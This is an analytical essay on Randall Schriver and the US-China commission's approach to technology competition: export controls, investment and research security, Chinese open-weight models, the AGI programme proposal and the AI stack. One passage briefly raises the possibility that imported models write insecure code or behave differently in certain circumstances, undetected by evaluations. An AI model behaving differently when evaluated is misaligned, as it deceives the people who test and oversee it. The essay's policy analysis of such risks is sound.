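If strict controls turn slow Chinese growth into fast growth, as critics argue, the American lead in 2030 would be five times, the same as if Washington had allowed access and Chinese production had stayed slow. In 2027, however, the lead would be about 12 times with controls and 7 times with access. If Chinese production grows at the same rate either way, controls clearly make the American lead larger. These estimates favour the claim that controls give the United States more time, provided that officials stop smuggling and unlicensed renting. They cover only computing power, and leave out the revenue that American firms would lose and any influence that Washington might gain from Chinese dependence.

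### Investment screening

Chinese investors can also acquire technology by buying the company that owns it, or by taking a small stake that comes with a board seat and access to its engineers. Schriver named "targeted investment" in 2019 as one of China's methods. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews such deals. It can clear a deal, attach conditions or recommend that the president block it. A 2018 law extended its reviews from takeovers to some minority stakes, including those in companies that hold critical technology or sensitive personal data. In 2019 the committee pressed the Chinese company Kunlun to sell the dating app Grindr, whose users' data could have exposed them to blackmail.

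In 2025 the Commission recommended a "rebuttable presumption of denial" for foreign investments that could help China become self-sufficient in critical technologies, or otherwise harm American economic or national security, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The investor would have to show that the deal was safe, whereas the committee currently has to identify a risk before it acts.

"Economic security" could cover almost any competitive industry, so the presumption could deter investors who pose no military risk. An honest investor could rebut it, but a start-up short of money may fail before that happens. The proposal may also have limited benefit, because Chinese direct investment in the United States had fallen far below its 2016 peak long before the Commission made it.

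Outbound screening covers American investment abroad. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have banned some American investments in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and required investors to report others. The main concern is the advice, contacts and credibility that an American venture capital firm brings, since China already has plenty of money. The Commission, which Schriver had already joined, recommended in its 2024 report a dedicated outbound investment office and a list of banned sectors that would match the export controls more closely. Congress put outbound screening into law in December 2025.

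The rules exempt most purchases of publicly traded shares, so large amounts of capital can still reach Chinese companies. The Commission's 2026 report described Hong Kong as an important source of international capital for mainland technology firms. According to Radio Free Asia, the report found that mainland-controlled companies made up 96 per cent of Hong Kong's stock market listings, by number, in the first half of 2026. But buying listed shares seldom transfers know-how, so the exemption weakens efforts to deny China capital more than efforts to protect technology.

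### Research security

Universities depend on sharing results, so the government has fewer ways to protect research without damaging it. It relies mainly on disclosure. Scientists applying for federal grants must report foreign funding and appointments, and universities must report large foreign gifts and contracts. Since 2022, federal law has also barred participants in certain foreign talent recruitment programmes from federally funded research. Export law treats giving a Chinese citizen in a Boston laboratory access to controlled technology as an export to China, although it generally exempts basic research that scientists intend to publish.

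These rules address what Schriver, in a 2019 briefing, called the exploitation of Chinese nationals' access to technology. He proposed no measure for universities in that briefing or in his November 2025 statement. He endorsed the Commission's 2025 report, which includes a quantum computing plan that would expand research fellowships and talent exchanges with allies.

Enforcement has been hard on researchers of Chinese origin. In November 2018 the Justice Department began its China Initiative to combat economic espionage through prosecutions. Some of its university cases concerned undisclosed Chinese ties rather than stolen secrets, and several failed. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. The department ended the programme in 2022.

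Yu Xie and colleagues published a survey in 2023 of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities. Forty-two per cent said they were afraid to conduct research, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. An advocacy group for Asian American scholars ran the survey, and worried scientists may have been more likely to respond. Even so, such departures could do serious harm by Schriver's own argument, because a scientist who moves to China takes far more expertise there than a published paper contains.

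Defenders of research security reply that disclosure rules apply to everyone and concern conduct, not ancestry. That is a good defence of the rules, but not of how prosecutors used them. Restricting dealings with particular institutions seems to fit the documented risk better. In the hydrophone case, the university in Xi'an was already on the Entity List, and prosecutors convicted the exporter without needing a new rule for American campuses.

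### Chinese models and American data

In 2026 the Commission also turned to technology coming into the United States. Chinese open-weight models are popular with American businesses, and the House Homeland Security Committee found that much of this use is hard to track. Companies choose the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best available, and the committee found no American open-weight alternative that competes on both price and performance. Its chairmen compared the models' spread to that of Huawei and ZTE equipment. Small rural phone carriers kept buying that equipment after Congress warned about it in 2012, and removing it cost billions of dollars.

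Radio Free Asia reported that the Commission wants independent security assessments and time-limited authorisations for Chinese open-weight models, but only when they are used in critical infrastructure, national security or work with sensitive personal data. A power company, for example, would need approval to use one in its control systems. The Commission also wants developers to disclose more about which model a product is built on.

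Limiting the proposal to sensitive uses makes sense, because the risk depends on how a company runs the model. A firm that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers need not send any data to China. The model itself might still write insecure code or behave differently in certain circumstances. The proposal is weakest against this danger, since the House Homeland Security Committee warned that ordinary evaluations may miss such differences. Authorisations that expire would at least require a new check as testing improves, but they would not address the lack of an American alternative, which is why companies chose Chinese models.

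The Commission proposed that data brokers should need a person's consent before selling or sharing personal information, in addition to the ban on sending sensitive data to recipients under Chinese jurisdiction. Congress had already restricted sales to such recipients in 2024, so the consent requirement is the larger change. It would reduce the amount of data in circulation, including data that a broker sells to a company in a third country, which could then resell it to China. The requirement would not stop China from stealing data. In 2020 the Justice Department charged four PLA officers with hacking the credit agency Equifax and taking records on nearly 150 million Americans. But closing the legal market would still make it harder to track people at a military base, because stolen records start to go out of date immediately, while a broker can supply new location records every day.

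## How Schriver describes the technology and AI competition

At a Brookings event in October 2019, Schriver said that people tend to declare that the United States and China are competing without asking what they are competing for. He answered that America wanted to keep a position in the international system from which it could protect "a liberal rules-based order". Keeping technology from the PLA was one way to do this.

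### A contest over order

The rules he had in mind were respect for the sovereignty of large and small countries, fair and reciprocal trade, the rule of law and the peaceful settlement of disputes. If China's authoritarian model prevailed, he expected other governments to lose some control over their political and economic decisions. He also thought that regional bodies such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations could become less independent, and that China might challenge freedom of navigation.

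Schriver distinguished competition from confrontation and conflict. He wanted competition to be a stable deterrent to war, and said Washington would cooperate with Beijing where their interests aligned. He planned to fly to China the following week for policy talks, and said the Pentagon's contacts with the PLA were meant to prevent accidents between forces that operate close together.

Schriver brought up technology twice in the speech. He said China was exporting facial recognition and surveillance tools to governments that were learning from its way of ruling, which made technology part of the contest over order. He also mentioned talks with allies on the "innovation base" and 5G. The 2017 National Security Strategy had used a similar phrase for the American network of companies, universities and laboratories that turns ideas into products. On 5G, Washington feared that allies would buy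 Huawei equipment that Beijing could use to spy on their networks or shut them down. This was a separate problem from technology leaking out of America.

Fair trade was one of the principles Schriver wanted to defend, so he was not calling for decoupling, which means cutting the economic ties between two countries. He wanted a "more lethal joint force" with modernised nuclear, space and cyber capabilities, but he saw the competition as more than an arms race. On his definition, the United States could lose ground without any change in the military balance, for instance if its allies came to depend on Chinese networks. The definition's weakness is that a country trying to sustain a position can never say it has finished, even though Schriver ended by speaking of "competing to prevail".

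### "Who is winning?"

In February 2025, Schriver and Michael Kuiken co-chaired a Commission hearing on Made in China 2025, the ten-year industrial plan that Beijing issued in 2015. According to the transcript, USCC's *Hearing on Made in China 2025* (2025), Kuiken credited Schriver with the question in the hearing's title, "Who Is Winning?"

In his written *Opening Statement of Vice Chair Randall Schriver* (2025), he argued that the plan's successes showed why Congress should take the Party's stated technology goals seriously. He said Beijing sought not only growth and self-sufficiency but also dominance and the world's dependence on China. He also said, as he had not in his 2019 briefing, that industrial policy must be seen in the context of Xi's goal of a world-class military, because military-civil fusion joins civilian technology to military innovation.

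The plan is good evidence that Beijing intends to pursue its stated goals and will spend heavily on them, but weaker evidence that it will succeed, because results differed by industry. The hearing's first panel covered three of those industries.

Drew Endy of Stanford University said that in 2012 he led the US delegation in a joint effort with Britain and China to write a strategy for synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. Britain and China adopted the strategy, but the United States did not. Endy said China had since taken an "all-of-nation" approach, which he considered bigger than military-civil fusion. For example, property families gave billions of dollars to turn a Shenzhen shoe factory into laboratories for the genomics company BGI. If he is right, better protection of American technology would have done little to slow China in this field, because China was carrying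 out a strategy that Americans had helped write.

China looks much further from winning in aviation. Kuiken said China was working to displace American and European manufacturers permanently, but Schriver introduced the aviation analyst Richard Aboulafia by saying his testimony would deal especially with China's difficulties in developing passenger jets. China's main airliner, the C919, entered service in 2023 with engines from a joint venture between GE and the French company Safran. Washington suspended sales of engine technology to the plane's manufacturer in May 2025 and allowed them again that July. This dependence on foreign engines leaves China some way from driving American and European manufacturers out of the market.

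Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, covered autonomous technologies and their military uses. Kuiken said China had made "incredible strides" in these technologies, in factories as well as in weapons, and Schriver mentioned drone swarms in his written statement. Civilian and military products are unusually similar in this field. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have flown drones made by DJI, a Shenzhen company that is the world's largest maker of consumer drones.

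A later panel considered whether Beijing's approach to innovation works, and two of its witnesses have written about the question. Barry Naughton, an economist at the University of California San Diego, has stressed how much Chinese industrial policy costs and how uncertain the returns are. Kyle Chan, then at Princeton, has argued that progress in one Chinese industry helps others, as phone batteries helped the makers of electric cars and drones. Judging each subsidy separately would miss those gains. But Naughton's concern still applies, since Beijing can't spend the same money on both a failing chip factory and something else.

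Schriver closed with what he called perhaps the most important question, whether the United States needed new measures to boost its capabilities and stop "leakage" to China or could rely on its innovators to run faster. He left the question open for the witnesses, but his written statement leans towards new measures. In it, he wrote that American export controls "came very late in the process" and called for quick and decisive action. He supported controls more clearly here than anywhere in his November 2025 statement on the annual report. His concern also extended beyond military technology to other industries, which he wanted to stop China from dominating as it had electric vehicles and solar panels.

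### The proposal for an AGI programme

The same written statement contains Schriver's most direct comment on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at every kind of mental work. He called the competition for it fierce and said the first country to deploy such technologies would in many cases gain a significant commercial and military advantage. He left this passage out when he spoke at the hearing.

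Three months earlier, in the first recommendation of its 2024 report, the Commission had asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The original Manhattan Project was the American effort that built the atomic bomb. Under the Commission's proposal, the government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The Pentagon would give its highest priority rating to orders for the supplies those companies needed, so manufacturers would have to fill them before other orders.

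Schriver was a commissioner at the time, but it is not publicly clear how he voted on this proposal. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, argued for it in the press. Schriver did not repeat the call in either of his 2025 opening statements. His view that being first gives a country an advantage would be a reason to support such a programme, but someone with that view could still prefer to leave the work to private companies.

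It is also unclear whether there is a race of this kind. Kyle Chan, by then at Brookings, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming for AGI (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). Some Chinese companies do want AGI, and the founder of DeepSeek has said so openly. But their ambitions do not amount to a national programme, and an American crash effort might help to create the Chinese programme it was supposed to beat. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the related objection that rivals would not wait while the United States built a decisive advantage, and might sabotage the project.

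In his statements on AI, Schriver treats it as a military and economic contest and does not discuss accidents or the possibility that people could lose control of advanced systems. In June 2026, when the Commission published a glossary of AI terms, he said that the competition over AI "carries real stakes for our security and our economy", according to USCC's *A Plain-English Guide to the AI Tech Stack* (2026). In his November 2025 statement, he returned to his 2019 theme of the threat to international order and warned that Chinese manoeuvres near Taiwan and the Philippines could lead to war through miscalculation. That statement does not mention AI.

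The accidents Schriver worries about are between ships and aircraft. His definition of competition would let him extend this concern to AI, because neither government gains from an AI system it cannot control. Presidents Biden and Xi set a precedent in November 2024, three days before the Commission published its AGI proposal, when they agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. A race makes such cooperation harder, since each side has a reason to skip tests that might slow it down.

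### The AI stack

The Commission's 2026 report covers more of the competition than the AGI proposal did. The Commission lists a chapter called "Silicon to Sovereignty", the first part of a study of China's attempt to control the AI stack "from Wafer to Weights". A wafer is the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips, and weights are a model's trained parameters. On this view, a country can lead in one layer of the stack while trailing in another.

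The report found that Huawei's Ascend chips and Cambricon's Siyuan chips still lag behind products from Nvidia and AMD, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). China is also behind in advanced chipmaking, memory, chipmaking tools and the software that programmers use to run AI on Nvidia's chips, Stan writes. The Commission called the gap in computing power "substantial" and attributed it largely to American export controls. The gap matters to the PLA because of what it calls "intelligentised warfare", the use of AI in weapons, command, targeting and logistics.

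These findings support stopping what Schriver calls leakage. But counting only the chips inside China understates the computing power available to Chinese companies. The report found that they had been accessing Nvidia chips through data centres in countries such as Malaysia. According to AsiaOne, a Reuters review identified more than $3 billion worth of Chinese computing projects with restricted Nvidia chips.

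China is much stronger in models. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the Commission, describes a feedback loop in which Chinese laboratories publish their models and charge low prices, so more people adopt them. Wide adoption leads to improvements, which attract more users. In March 2026 Alibaba's Qwen was the largest model family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, with more than 100,000 versions built by developers. Export controls may slow the training of the next Qwen model, but they cannot remove the copies developers already have.

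Data may be another Chinese strength. According to the Shanghai news site Guancha's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), the Commission's staff warned in an August 2026 brief that American AI companies had nearly used up the text on the open internet, while China was collecting records that web crawlers can't reach from factories, businesses and machines. Such records are useful for training robots, including military ones. Kuiken told reporters that a national data strategy was the Commission's most important recommendation on the subject. This is a proposal for running faster, since it concerns how America uses its own data.

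The answer to Schriver's question differs by layer and depends on what winning means. The American lead in computing power could be decisive if winning means building AGI first, but cheap open models and industrial data count for more if it means using AI most widely. Schriver has not said which definition he believes is right. In 2025 he referred to the first country to "deploy" a technology, which fits either one.

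### The visit to China

In July 2026 Schriver led the Commission's first official visit to China since 2019. He said it was meant to understand the state of relations, not to "reset" them, according to CNA's *理解兩國關係 美中經濟安全檢討委員會7年來首訪中* (2026). Afterwards he said the delegation had gone to "test our analysis against the ground truth" and had welcomed disagreement with the Commission's annual report.

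The delegation met Chinese officials, think tanks and some industry representatives, but the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission said it did not get many of the meetings it sought, including some with leading technology companies. Kuiken called that "itself a data point". The commissioners intend to return at least once a year, as Li (2026) reports in *US congressional group plans annual visits to China*.

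The data point is hard to interpret because a company would have good reason to avoid American investigators whether or not it had military contracts. Guancha quotes Denis Simon, a longtime analyst of Chinese technology, as saying that Beijing regards the Commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder. Guancha is hostile to the Commission, but Simon's explanation is convincing because Congress created the Commission to recommend policy. The Commission's reports have called for closer scrutiny of Chinese AI, supply chains and scientific cooperation, so an executive who spoke frankly would gain little and could reasonably fear that a careless answer would appear in the next report as grounds for a sanction.

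The missing meetings are therefore very weak evidence of whether the companies work with the PLA, but they do limit what the Commission can learn. Procurement notices show what a company sold to the military, but its managers could explain why they took the work or turned it down.

### How much to decouple

Michael McFaul, a Stanford political scientist and former US ambassador to Russia, argues for what he calls selective decoupling. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul (2026) says a sharp break would cost more than $1 trillion in lost American sales over a decade. He doubts it would work, since developing countries will keep buying cheap Chinese cars and AI models unless someone offers them an alternative. He also thinks trade helps protect Taiwan, because China would lose more by invading while its economy depends on the rest of the world.

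Much of this is compatible with Schriver's position. McFaul would deny China the most sophisticated AI chips, even though he accepts that controls have led Beijing to spend more on its own. He would end research collaborations that help modernise the PLA, and keep Chinese military and intelligence officers out of American universities. The Commission has also made selective proposals. Radio Free Asia reported that one would use long-term purchase commitments to help India supply more of the drug ingredients that America now buys from China.

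McFaul and Schriver disagree over how easily dangerous trade can be separated from the rest. McFaul wants to cut ties where they threaten core security or economic interests and to keep or expand them elsewhere, and he sees value in some contact between American and Chinese AI researchers. In his 2025 statement, Schriver treats China's civilian industrial policy as part of its military build-up, which makes the two kinds of trade harder to separate. For example, an American carmaker that buys batteries from China gets a cheaper product and gives its supplier a reason to want peace, but the purchase also helps fund an industry whose batteries power drones. McFaul's rule does not settle this case until someone decides how much military benefit is too much. Schriver has not named a threshold either, and without one his reasoning could justify restricting almost any advanced industry.
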